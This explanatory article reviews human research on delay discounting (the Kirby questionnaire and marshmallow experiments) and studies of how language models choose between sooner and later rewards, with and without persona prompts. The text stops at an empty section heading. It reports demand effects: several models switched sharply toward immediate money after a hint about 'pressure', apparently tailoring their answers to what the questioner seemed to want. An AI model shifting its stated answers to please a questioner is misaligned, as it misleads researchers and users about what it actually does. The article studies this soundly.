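# Do language models reproduce human impulsivity and self-control when they take on human characters?

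## Impulsive choice, self-control and how they are measured in people

Impulsive choice means taking a smaller reward soon over a larger one later. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people for decades, mostly by offering them a choice between some money today and more money in a few weeks or months. The answers differ between groups. For instance, people who use heroin give up more future money to get cash now than comparable people who use no drugs. Researchers have recently begun to put the same questions to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These networks learn from human writing, and a user can tell them to answer as a five-year-old or as a person with an addiction. The human tests measure less than the word "impulsivity" suggests, so we need to know what they capture before we can judge whether a model becomes impatient as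 such people are, and what its answers express if it does.

In everyday speech, "impulsive" describes several different things. Someone who sells an old phone to a shop for $50 today, when a friend would pay $100 for it next month, makes an impulsive choice. Someone who blurts out a reply in a meeting before the question has ended commits an impulsive action, which is a failure to hold back or stop an act once the temptation is there. Self-control is acting on a longer-term aim when a nearer temptation pulls the other way, as when a person saving for a flat walks past a sale with money in their pocket.

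People can choose a sooner reward after careful thought. In *Fenneman, Frankenhuis, and Todd's (2022) review of formal impulsivity models*, van Baal, Hohwy and colleagues describe a person who talks to financial advisers, does the sums many times and decides that it is time to enjoy the retirement money. Other people put off pleasures by habit, with little thought, and often regret it afterwards. Van Baal and colleagues therefore object to treating choices between sums of money paid at different times as a measure of impulsivity in general.

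In practice the traits overlap somewhat. In *Intertemporal Impatience Across Mental Health in a Community Sample*, Burghoorn, Roelofs and colleagues (2026) gave 899 Dutch adults in their thirties many questionnaires and five hypothetical choices between €100 today and a larger sum in a year. The more impatient people reported more nicotine use and more motor impulsivity (acting on the spur of the moment), and they scored higher on a broad dimension that included attention-deficit symptoms and low self-control. At the level of single questions, most of the link came from items about acting without forethought and about handling money. The money choices therefore carry some information about how a person behaves more generally, but not enough to infer one from the other.

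### How value falls with delay

Delay discounting means that a reward is worth less to a person the longer they have to wait for it. Three formulas describe it, where A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay and V is what the reward is worth to the person now.

The exponential formula is V = A × e^(−rD), where r sets how quickly value falls with delay. Each extra day of waiting removes the same fraction of the remaining value.

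The hyperbolic formula is V = A / (1 + kD), where k is the discount rate. A higher k means a less patient person. A reward's value drops quickly over the first days of delay and then more and more slowly. It halves after 1/k days, so a person with k = 0.1 per day values $100 in ten days the same as $50 now.

The quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta formula, which economists associate with David Laibson, sets V = A for an immediate reward and V = β × δ^D × A for a delayed one. The factor β, between 0 and 1, lowers the value of a delayed reward by the same proportion however long the delay. The factor δ, usually just below 1, discounts the reward exponentially as the delay grows.

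The choice of formula matters because of preference reversal, in which someone plans to wait for the larger reward but takes the smaller one when it becomes immediate. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.1 per day might be offered $50 now or $100 in 30 days. The $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.1 × 30) = 25 now, so the chooser takes the $50. If both rewards are delayed by another 60 days, the $50 is worth 50 / (1 + 0.1 × 60), about 7.1, and the $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.1 × 90) = 10. The chooser now prefers the $100, although the amounts and the 30 days between them haven't changed. As the dates approach, the two values become equal, at about 16.7, when the $50 is 20 days away. After that, the chooser prefers the $50.

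An exponential chooser never does this. Suppose that value halves every 15 days, so that $100 in 30 days is again worth 25 against 50 for the immediate sum. Add 60 days to both and the values become 3.1 for the $50 and 1.6 for the $100. Everything has shrunk, but the smaller reward is still worth exactly twice as much as the larger one. The algebra is short. With t days added to both dates, the value of the $50 divided by the value of the $100 is

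50e^(−rt) / 100e^(−r(t + 30)) = 0.5 × e^(30r)

and t has dropped out. Whichever reward the chooser prefers at one distance, the chooser prefers at every distance.

The beta-delta formula allows preference reversals, but only when one reward becomes immediate. With β = 0.45 and, for simplicity, δ = 1, $100 in 30 days is worth $45, less than $50 now. When both rewards are in the future, β reduces the value of both, so the larger is worth $45 and the smaller $22.50.

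Steep discounting is therefore different from trouble with self-control. A steep exponential discounter takes the sooner reward, as they had always intended. A hyperbolic discounter intends to wait for the larger reward but later switches to the sooner one, and needs self-control to keep to the original plan.

Human choices seem to follow a hyperbolic curve more closely than an exponential one. In *Discounting of Delayed Rewards in Opioid-Dependent Outpatients*, Madden, Bickel and Jacobs (1999) fitted both curves to the decisions of people in treatment for opioid dependence, and the hyperbolic curve fitted significantly better. The same people discounted delayed heroin more steeply than delayed money, so a person's discount rate can differ between rewards.

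### The Kirby questionnaire

The most common way to estimate k from a short test is the Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 choices between money today and more money later. The *Monetary-Choice Questionnaire* entry in PhenX, a public catalogue of standard research measures, lists each item with the k at which a person would be indifferent between the two sums. Setting the smaller sum equal to the discounted value of the larger one gives k = (larger / smaller − 1) / D.

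For the choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, the calculation is (55/54 − 1) / 117, or about 0.00016. Only someone who hardly discounts at all would wait almost four months for an extra dollar. For $11 today or $30 in 7 days, it is (30/11 − 1) / 7, or about 0.25. The money nearly triples in a week, so anyone who takes the $11 is discounting very steeply.

The other items lie between these two. All the items fall into nine groups of three, and those in the same group have nearly the same indifference point but different sums and delays. The table gives one item from each group and the delay at which a person with that item's k would value a reward at half its amount.

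| k at indifference (per day) | One of the three items | Wait that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | $54 today or $55 in 117 days | about 17 years |
| 0.0004 | $28 today or $30 in 179 days | 2,500 days |
| 0.001 | $54 today or $60 in 111 days | 1,000 days |
| 0.0025 | $49 today or $60 in 89 days | 400 days |
| 0.006 | $55 today or $75 in 61 days | 167 days |
| 0.016 | $34 today or $50 in 30 days | 63 days |
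| 0.041 | $27 today or $50 in 21 days | 24 days |
| 0.10 | $25 today or $60 in 14 days | 10 days |
| 0.25 | $11 today or $30 in 7 days | 4 days |

To score the test by hand, a researcher finds the point in this ordering where the respondent switches from taking the money today to waiting, then estimates k as the geometric mean of the values on either side. Someone who takes the money today on every item up to 0.006 and waits on every item from 0.016 upwards gets the square root of 0.006 × 0.016, which is about 0.0098. A person who always waits gets 0.00016 and a person who never waits gets 0.25, so the test cannot measure how far beyond those values a person's k lies.

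Respondents do not always switch at a single point. The scorer then picks the k that agrees with the largest share of their answers and reports that share as the respondent's consistency. If consistency is too low, the estimate is meaningless. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting*, an experiment on blood sugar and discounting, set 80% as the minimum consistency for keeping a person's data.

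The questionnaire also cannot detect preference reversals, because the smaller reward comes today in all 27 items. Detecting a reversal requires the same person to choose between two future dates as well. A Kirby score therefore assumes the hyperbolic curve without testing it.

The best-known human result comes from *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999), which gave such choices to 56 heroin users and 60 people of similar age who used no drugs. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving the reward they had picked on one randomly drawn item, so the choices were not purely hypothetical. The heroin users' discount rates were on average twice those of the controls, and people with higher rates also described themselves as more impulsive on questionnaires. Later papers quote the rates as k = 0.013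 for controls and 0.025 for heroin users. One of these papers, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), gave the same test to language models.

The average discount rate among heroin users is twice that of controls. Under the formula, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days at the control average and after 40 days at the heroin average. On the questionnaire, this difference is a single step, which changes the answers to only three of the 27 items. On one of them, someone at the control average would wait for $50 in 30 days, while someone at the heroin average would take $34 today. A language model that played a heroin user by taking the immediate money every time would therefore exaggerate the difference.

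Kirby and Petry (2004), in *Heroin and cocaine abusers have higher discount rates for delayed rewards*, found higher discount rates in heroin and cocaine users than in alcoholics or people who used no drugs. MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues (2011), in *Delayed Reward Discounting and Addictive Behavior*, assembled 64 comparisons from 46 studies. The direction of cause is less clear. Van Baal and colleagues describe the correlations between steep discounting and various disorders as modest, and add that a disorder may put a person into circumstances that encourage steep discounting.

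*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) describes a person's discount rate, k, as stable enough over a year to count as a trait. It draws on a retest that Kirby published in 2009, in which the logarithms of people's discount rates, measured a year apart, correlated at 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is respectable for a psychological measure, but it means that about half of the variation between people in the second test could not be predicted from the first.

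### The marshmallow experiments

Respondents to the Kirby questionnaire read two sums and tick a box, which involves no temptation in the ordinary sense. In the experiments that Walter Mischel and colleagues began at Stanford University's Bing Nursery School in the late 1960s, by contrast, the child had to keep waiting with the treat in reach. In the standard version, an experimenter offers the child one marshmallow now, or two if the child can wait until the experimenter comes back, and then leaves the room. The child can give in at any moment by ringing a bell. The test therefore mixes impulsive choice with impulsive action, because a child may sincerely choose to wait for two marshmallows and still take the one before the experimenter returns.

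In one early experiment, 75% of the children gave in, after just under six minutes on average. The test became famous because of the follow-ups, which *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* traces over roughly fifty years. Preschoolers who had waited longer scored higher as teenagers on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and their parents reported that they had better self-regulation. Waiting time had a correlation of 0.57 with the mathematics score, which is very high for a few minutes' behaviour at the age of four. Mischel and colleagues took the waiting time as an early sign of a lasting personal quality.

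Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, asked whether children in the marshmallow test might be choosing sensibly, since waiting is worthwhile only if the second marshmallow arrives. The 28 children, aged about four and a half on average, first did an art project. The experimenter gave each child worn crayons and promised better art supplies for waiting, then gave each child a small sticker and promised nicer ones for waiting. For half of the children, she returned both times with what she had promised. For the other half, she returned both times empty-handed, apologised, and suggested using the worn crayons and small sticker instead. All the children then took the marshmallow test.

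Children who had dealt with the reliable experimenter waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds for those whose experimenter had broken promises. Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group lasted the full 15 minutes, against one of 14 in the other group. The experimenters had assigned the children at random, so inborn differences in self-control are unlikely to explain the gap. The two groups also smiled and fidgeted about equally at the start of the wait, which suggests that disappointment was not the cause.

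The sample was small, but other experiments support the finding. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds at baseline, 535 seconds after an adult had broken commitments with bad results, and 394 seconds after an adult had broken commitments with good results. This suggests that sulking over a loss was not the whole cause, because children who got good results also waited less than the baseline group. Trust in another child matters too. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner had promised to wait as well than when the partner sounded unsure.

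The link between the marshmallow test and later outcomes has also shrunk. The early follow-ups reached only 185 of 653 children, and the strong correlations came from a few dozen of them, all from the Stanford University community. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, used a much larger American study that followed children from birth, and focused on 552 whose mothers had no college degree. These children took a seven-minute version of the test at four and a half. Before adjustment, a child who waited one standard deviation longer scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on school achievement at 15. When the researchers compared children with similar family income, home environment, mother's education and early abilities, the figure fell to 0.08. When they also matched the children on skills and behaviour at the time of the test, it was 0.05, too small to distinguish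 from zero. Waiting had almost no relation to behaviour problems at 15, even before adjustment.

Self-control may still matter, because the final adjustment removes differences in memory, early reading and problem behaviour at four and a half, and some of those abilities are probably part of what lets a child wait. The 0.05 therefore applies only to whether teaching a child only how to wait would help later on. The 0.08 is the fairer figure for self-control in a broad sense, though it is only a third of the raw association. The seven-minute limit is also a weakness, because 45% of these children reached it. But after the adjustment for background, children who had waited as little as 20 seconds did about as well at 15 as those who had waited all seven minutes, so a longer test would hardly have restored the old result.

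Both waiting and questionnaire answers can therefore reflect a person's beliefs and circumstances as well as how well they resist temptation. A perfectly patient person who sees a 98% chance of receiving the $55 should take the $54 today, since 98% of $55 is $53.90. If the choice were $11 today or $30 in a week, they would have to see a more than 63% chance of not being paid before taking the smaller sum. Someone with an overdue bill may also prefer money now. All of these people get a higher k and cannot be distinguished by their score from someone who simply cannot wait. Ozer and Nti conclude that if a language model's k changes with the situation, it is better described as a passing state than as a trait.

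### Language models and assigned characters

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on an enormous body of human text. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. After enough repetitions, the network can continue nearly any kind of text, from an economics paper on discounting to the diary of someone in withdrawal. Developers then usually train it further, on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, until it answers as a helpful assistant. This assistant character is the trained model's default way of presenting itself. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person, such as a five-year-old child. Some persona prompts are more general. Ozer and Nti,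 for example, told models to "assume you have human-like impulses", including stress and frustration. In reasoning before answering, also called chain of thought, the model writes out its thinking before it chooses. This can change the choice because the model produces its text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. A model that has just written that $11 would become $30 within a week is more likely to pick the $30.

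There are two main explanations for a language model's impulsive answers. On the role-play account, the model is portraying a character, not expressing a preference of its own. On the preference account, the model has stable, organised preferences and its choices express them.

Asking the model does not settle the matter. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model answered questions about taking up to 20 cents at once or 20 cents in four weeks. When the user asked how it knew, the model replied that it had no personal preferences and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making". This reply fits the role-play account, but the model produced it the same way it produced the choice, by continuing a text, and people have written many sentences in which a machine denies having wishes of its own.

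## How models choose between sooner and later rewards when given no character

To tell whether a persona prompt makes a model more impulsive, we need to know how the model chooses without one. Researchers who tested models from 2022 and 2023 mostly found them less patient than people, while those who tested models in 2026 found them more patient. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from comparing the models with different groups of people. We also need to know whether a model's answers stay consistent when the wording, the order or the amounts change. If they don't, the discount rate only summarizes inconsistent answers, and there is no preference for a persona prompt to alter.

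### The early models looked impatient

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between 1,000 tokens of an imaginary currency in a month and more tokens later. The later reward came one month to three years after the sooner one, and the extra tokens amounted to yearly interest of between 5% and 200%. For a gap of one year, the later reward ranged from 1,050 to 3,000 tokens. Neither reward was immediate, so the results could not reflect any special preference for getting something today. The sooner reward was listed first in half of the questions, because models tend to favour whichever option they read first.

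At first the models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences. Goli and Singh got around this by telling the model to assume it was a survey participant and by writing its first reply, in which it agreed to choose. A survey participant is a much vaguer character than a five-year-old, but the model is still asked to answer as someone, and survey participants are usually people. The results therefore describe models playing an unspecified respondent.

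GPT-3.5 took the later reward 22% of the time. Offers for a three-year gap ranged from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens, but across all the delays, larger offers did not make it measurably more likely to wait. No discount rate can describe these answers, because a larger later reward is always worth more in the exponential, hyperbolic and beta-delta formulas. GPT-3.5 could compare amounts to some extent, since it took the larger reward 74% of the time when both came on the same date, though a sensible chooser would always do so. It seems to have chosen by date first and considered the amounts only when the dates were the same.

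GPT-4 did respond to the amounts. Goli and Singh described its choices with the exponential formula again, written like compound interest as V = A / (1 + R)^t, where t is the delay in years and R is the yearly discount rate. They looked for the R that made GPT-4's actual choices most likely, allowing for noise that could sometimes lead it to pick the option with the lower value. The estimate was about 1.9, or 190% a year, and ranged from about 1.7 to 2.2 depending on the language of the question. At a rate of 1.9, 1,000 tokens in a year are worth about 345 tokens now.

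Writing out its reasoning before answering made GPT-4 more patient. It chose the later reward 34.5% of the time, compared with 16% when it answered directly, and its yearly discount rate fell to between 1.2 and 1.5. In its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote more about risk and uncertainty when the gap between the two dates was longer. Part of its apparent impatience may therefore be doubt about whether the reward will arrive, as with the children who had met an unreliable experimenter.

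Even the models' lower discount rates were far above human ones. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 in English about US dollars instead of tokens, its rate was 1.188. The American experiments they cite found rates between 0.04 and 0.3, and the two studies they cite for Denmark found 0.28 and 0.252. They concluded that both models were less patient than people.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, reached the same conclusion with a different task. They gave nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a sum between nothing and $1,000 immediately, and asked each question 100 times. The immediate sum at which a model switched from mostly waiting to mostly taking the money now showed how much it valued the delayed $1,000.

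Before fitting a discount curve, the researchers checked that each model preferred some money to none and valued the $1,000 less as the wait grew. Only three of the nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the other six had no discount rate that could sensibly be compared with a human one. All three that passed discounted more steeply than people.

Other early results were more mixed. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran 35 models through seven psychology experiments, including a series of choices between money sooner and money later. Google's text-bison and Meta's Llama 2 70B were short-sighted, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Anthropic's early Claude were far-sighted. GPT-4 behaved much like the average person, although two other studies (Goli and Singh; Ross and colleagues) had found it much less patient than people.

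The chat version of Llama 2 70B was also far-sighted. Meta made it by training the short-sighted version further to hold conversations and give answers that people rate highly. Training a model into an assistant character may therefore change its patience even before it gets a persona prompt. However, this is only one pair of models, and each gave a single fixed answer to every question.

### The 2026 models look patient

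Ozer and Nti gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven models in September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used no system prompt (the instructions developers usually place before a conversation) and did not ask the models to take on a character. Each model answered all 27 items 30 times, each time in a new conversation with the items in random order.

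The questionnaire is more than twenty years old, so the models' training data may well include it, along with papers on how people answer it. Ozer and Nti multiplied all the sums by 1.3 in half of the runs to guard against memorised answers. This scaling doesn't change the k that an item tests for, which depends only on the delay and the ratio of the two sums.

The median k ranged from 0.0003 in the most patient model to 0.006 in the least patient. All seven models' medians were below 0.013, the k for people who did not use drugs in Kirby, Petry and Bickel's study.

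*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports similar numbers. The Claude and Gemini models and the small open model Qwen3-8B had a k of 0.0016, and the smaller Qwen3-4B had 0.0025. However, the researchers told each Qwen model that it was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. A person like that has no pressing need for cash, so the prompt may have encouraged patience, which makes Ozer and Nti's figures the better baseline.

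A k of 0.0016 falls between two groups of items on the questionnaire. A model with this score generally takes $54 today over $60 in 111 days, but waits 89 days for $60 when the alternative is $49 today. Taking the $54 means turning down a return of about 41% a year. Someone who compared the offers with a savings account would hardly ever take the money today, since even the least generous item, $55 in 117 days instead of $54 today, pays about 6% a year. These models are patient compared with Kirby's participants, but most of them do not choose just by comparing the returns with savings interest.

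### Which people the models are compared with

Goli and Singh's yearly rates (R) and Kirby's daily k come from different formulas, so we can't compare them directly, but we can use each to calculate the share of a reward's value left after the same wait. After 180 days, that share is 1 / (1 + 180k) under Kirby's hyperbolic formula and 1 / (1 + R)^(180/365) under Goli and Singh's yearly one. For GPT-4, it is 1 / 2.9^0.493, or about 0.59.

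| Who chose | Discount rate | Value left after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient of Ozer and Nti's seven models (2026) | k = 0.0003 | 95% |
| Danish adults | 28% a year | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B as a 35-year-old with a stable job (2026) | k = 0.0025 | 69% |
| GPT-4, asked about US dollars (2023) | 119% a year | 68% |
| GPT-4, asked about tokens (2023) | 190% a year | 59% |
| Least patient of Ozer and Nti's seven models (2026) | k = 0.006 | 48% |
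| Kirby's controls | k = 0.013 | 30% |
| Kirby's heroin users | k = 0.025 | 18% |

GPT-4's 59% in 2023 corresponds to a k of about 0.004, which is within the range of the 2026 models, even though GPT-4 was supposedly impatient and they are supposedly patient. Goli and Singh would have called GPT-4 remarkably patient if they had compared it with Kirby's controls. Likewise, a model with a k of 0.0025 looks patient next to those controls but impatient next to the Danes. These two groups of people are further apart in k than the most and least patient of the seven models.

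Kirby's controls are the natural comparison for the 2026 models, since both answered the same questionnaire. But the researchers chose those controls to match heroin users, and the questionnaire offered only small sums, so the controls' average is not a measure of human patience in general. Current models can safely be called more patient than ordinary people on the Kirby questionnaire, but whether they are more patient overall is an open question.

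The conversion also depends on the length of the wait. Two choosers who value a reward similarly at 180 days can differ widely over longer waits, because an exponential curve keeps falling at the same rate while a hyperbolic one flattens out. After two years, a hyperbolic k of 0.0025 leaves 35% of a reward's value, while GPT-4's exponential rate leaves 12%. Half a year is a fair point of comparison because both experiments included waits of about that length. Even so, the tasks and prompts differed too much for the comparison to show that models have become more patient since 2023.

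### Whether the answers amount to a preference

A discount rate describes a preference only if the answers used to calculate it follow some basic rules. Raising the later reward should never make waiting less attractive. The choice should also stay the same when someone repeats the question, rewords it without changing its content, relabels the options or reverses their order.

Models are fairly consistent by the Kirby questionnaire's own standard. Qwen3-8B was consistent in 25 of its 27 answers (93%), compared with 96% for Kirby's controls. But a model that is consistent within one fixed format can still change its answers when the format changes. When the researchers varied the later sum to find the exact point at which the Qwen models switched between the sooner and later rewards, the results were far less orderly.

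*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* also reports a broader test of 30 models. Each prompt offered a choice between an investment paying $20,000 in 6 months and one paying $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in 10 years. Most prompts also included a deadline between one month and 50 years away and an instruction to choose the option that would bring the greatest benefit within that time. The researchers varied the order of the options, their labels and the framing of the decision, which gave 960 prompts for each model.

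The informative deadlines are one, two and five years. At each of these, the $20,000 has arrived but the larger sum has not, so the larger investment is useless for the stated purpose. The researchers defined a model's coherence as its share of correct choices at these deadlines.

In 47% to 53% of cases, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, chose the investment that could not pay out in time. The rate was near 50% because the model nearly always took the option listed first, and half of the prompts listed the larger sum first. Swapping the order of the options changed its answer at least 94% of the time at these deadlines. An older version, Qwen3-4B, did worse, choosing the undeliverable investment about three quarters of the time.

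The best models, with a coherence of 95% to 100%, included the Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The researchers suspect that the Claude models used a shortcut instead of reasoning about delivery, because they almost always took the $20,000 for deadlines under ten years and the larger sum at ten years. This is weak evidence, since the larger sum arrives at exactly ten years and a model that reasoned correctly would switch there too. The better evidence is that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to choose by the order in which the options were listed at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, where the larger sum is the obvious choice. Claude Opus 4.7 kept choosing the larger sum at least 97% of the time.

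The deadline test measures whether a model can apply a constraint, which is not the same as how much it values the future. The prompts without a deadline come closer to that. Here the models had no correct answer to find, and their results look quite different:

| Model | Chose the 10-year sum when it came second | Chose it when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
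| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked whichever option was presented second, so its 55% overall rate of choosing the larger sum does not indicate even a mild preference for waiting. Yet it had handled the one- to five-year deadlines perfectly. The small Qwen model failed the deadline test but steadily preferred the larger sum when there was no deadline. A model can therefore reason well about time without having a stable preference about it, and vice versa.

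Some models waited more often when the later reward was larger, as expected. GPT-5.4 chose to wait on 20 of 32 prompts when the later sum was $100,000, and on all 32 when it was $300,000 or $500,000. Growing $20,000 into $100,000 over the nine and a half years between the two payments takes a return of about 18% a year, and growing it into $300,000 takes about 33%. GPT-5.4's choices therefore roughly fit a yearly discount rate around or a little above 18%, not far from the Danish figure. At the 190% yearly rate that Goli and Singh estimated for GPT-4, $500,000 in ten years would be worth about $12 today.

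The small Qwen model chose to wait on 30 of 32 prompts at $100,000, all 32 at $300,000 and 30 at $500,000. The drop at $500,000 technically breaks the rule that more reward should never make waiting less attractive, but it comes from two answers, and the model waited so often at every amount that the size of the reward could make little difference.

The framing of the decision also affected many models' choices. The eight versions included a decision by the head of a household, by a committee and by someone told to think about the long term, and some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between versions. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a committee might properly plan further ahead than an individual. Still, a single percentage for a model reflects one wording of the question more than the model itself.

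### Preference reversals in larger and newer models

Neither the Kirby questionnaire nor the deadline test can detect preference reversals. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen classic questions about human biases, 100 times each. One question was about hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that produces such reversals. The models were released between 2022 and 2024 and are now well behind the best available. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the irrational answer most people give), or neither.

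GPT-4 gave the rational answer to the question about time all 100 times. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer all 100 times, and Llama 3 70B gave it 93 times. The models' answers were very stable under repetition, but the human-like answer is itself inconsistent, because it implies preferences that change as the date approaches.

Of the sixteen questions Bini and colleagues asked, ten were about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, and better models answered these more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of them correctly most of the time, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. The trend reversed on the six questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave the human-like answer most of the time on one, Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 3 Opus on four. Across the model families, the newer generation gave clearly more human-like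 answers to the preference questions. Larger models gave clearly fewer rational answers to them, but their increase in human-like answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

Five of the six preference questions concern risk, so we can learn little about patience from the trend. Bini and colleagues suggest that newer models get more training on human ratings, which could make their preferences more like the raters', but they did not test this. Results from Coda-Forno and colleagues offer some support, since models with such training behaved more like people across their experiments as a whole. However, the two versions of Llama 2 70B do not fit this explanation well, because the one with this training was far-sighted, while people generally lean towards sooner rewards.

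A simpler possible explanation is that the models are repeating what they have read. The question about time comes from an example in a widely read review of research on discounting, so a model that has read more about human biases may recognise it and supply the typical human answer. Asking the models to think like a rational investor did not remove the biases, and raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 percentage points on average.

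### How a sentence about pressure changes the answers

Ozer and Nti then tested whether pressure makes models impatient, as it often does people. They began some conversations with a short story of repeated failure, criticism and frustration that never mentioned pressure. They began others by telling the model to think that it was under pressure and asking for honest responses. In a third version, the model first answered the questionnaire with no added prompt, then received the pressure instruction and the same questions in the same conversation.

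| Comparison | How many times higher k was | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Story of failure, new conversation | 1.4 | 1.12 to 1.75 |
| The same, without runs that gave one letter throughout | 1.1 | 0.93 to 1.32 |
| Pressure sentence, new conversation | 2.8 | 2.21 to 3.56 |
| Pressure sentence after a first set of answers | 12.6 | 9.73 to 16.56 |

These multiples are large enough to change how a model compares with people. An unusually patient model, with a k of 0.001, values a reward in 180 days at 85% of its amount. If k rises 2.8-fold, this drops to 66%. If a single sentence sent at the right moment raises k 12.6-fold, it drops to 31%, almost the same as for Kirby's controls.

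The most likely cause is a demand effect, a change in answers that comes from guessing what the questioner wants. Repeating the questions and asking for honest answers this time suggests that the first answers were wrong or insincere, and mentioning pressure shows which way the new ones should go. In 87% of the 209 conversations with both sets of answers, the model moved towards the immediate money, and it moved the other way in only 1.4%. The first answers did not differ from those in other fresh conversations, so these conversations had not started out unusual.

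In an early trial that Ozer and Nti ran through ordinary chat services, the Qwen model first chose to wait every time, on the grounds that an AI has no pressing need for money and no "subjective time preference". After the follow-up message, it took the immediate money on 21 of the 27 items. Its need for money had not changed, and nothing was at stake in either set of answers. The model may have switched to portraying a stressed person, but it would still have been responding to what the researchers seemed to be asking for.

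The story of failure and criticism had hardly any effect once Ozer and Nti set aside the runs in which a model gave the same letter to every item. Those runs don't measure patience, because the k of a model that always answers "A" depends on where the immediate reward was placed. If stress itself had made the models impatient, the story should have had a considerable effect as well. The comparison isn't perfect, because the story may have been a weaker description of stress than the word "pressure".

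The effect also varied by model. In new conversations, the pressure sentence raised k mainly in Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Opus, while k did not change in GPT-5.6, Kimi or Claude Sonnet. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet come from the same developer and generation, so a company's general approach to training can't explain the difference. The 2.8-fold figure averages models that reacted with models that did not, so it describes neither group well.

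Ozer and Nti never repeated the questions without mentioning pressure, so their results can't show how much of the 12.6-fold rise would come from being asked again and how much also requires the hint about pressure. Still, the same sentence raised k about 4.5 times as much after a first set of answers as it did in a new conversation. A researcher who asks a model for its own choices and then, in the same chat, for those of an impulsive person could therefore mistake this reaction to being asked again for the effect of the character. The baseline and the persona prompt need separate conversations to avoid this.

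## Models told they are children or crave sweets

Without an assigned character, the newest models mostly choose the larger, later reward on the Kirby questionnaire, so a persona prompt has plenty of room to make them less patient. Several research teams have tried this with written versions of the marshmallow test, telling a model that it is a child, an old person or someone who craves sweets. These experiments show which choices a model associates with the person described, and we can compare those choices with what such people actually do. They can't measure impulsive action as the original test did, because the model has no real marshmallow to resist and no real wait.

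### GPT-4 as a small child

*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) told GPT-4 that it was Janice, a child aged two, three, four or five. Janice could have one candy now or two candies in two hours, and GPT-4 had to continue the sentence "Janice decides to". The researchers collected ten answers for each age. They also tried a wait of 15 minutes, as in the original marshmallow experiment.

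| Janice's age | Waited when the delay was 2 hours | Waited when the delay was 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The shorter wait made Janice more patient, but with ten answers per age, only the change at age three is clearly more than chance. Coletta and colleagues wondered whether GPT-4 was too rational, since a real two-year-old may not understand time well enough to prefer a 15-minute wait to a two-hour one.

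Real children also wait longer as they get older. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, four-year-olds waited an average of 644 seconds out of a possible 900, and three-year-olds waited 457. But real four-year-olds vary far more than GPT-4's did. Many of the four-and-a-half-year-olds in Watts, Duncan and Quan's study gave in within seven minutes, whereas GPT-4 playing four-year-old Janice waited every time. Part of this difference may be because GPT-4 had no real candy in front of it. In a 1970 experiment by Mischel and Ebbesen that Coletta and colleagues use for comparison, most children failed to wait when they could see the treats, but about 75% waited when the treats were out of sight.

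The marshmallow test probably appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 might have been repeating the published result. To check, the researchers changed the offer. Five-year-old Janice, who had waited two hours for a second candy, took the candy at once when the alternative was two bitter melons, or when the wait was two years. GPT-4 could not have copied these answers from the original experiment. But Janice also agreed to wait two months for a second candy, which few five-year-olds would do. When the prompt said she disliked bitter tastes, she still waited two hours for a second bitter melon, hoping to trade both for something sweet. These are single examples, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would answer that way. They suggest GPT-4 combined general knowledge about children with a poor estimate of how long a delay feels to them.

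### A marshmallow test with 19,200 runs

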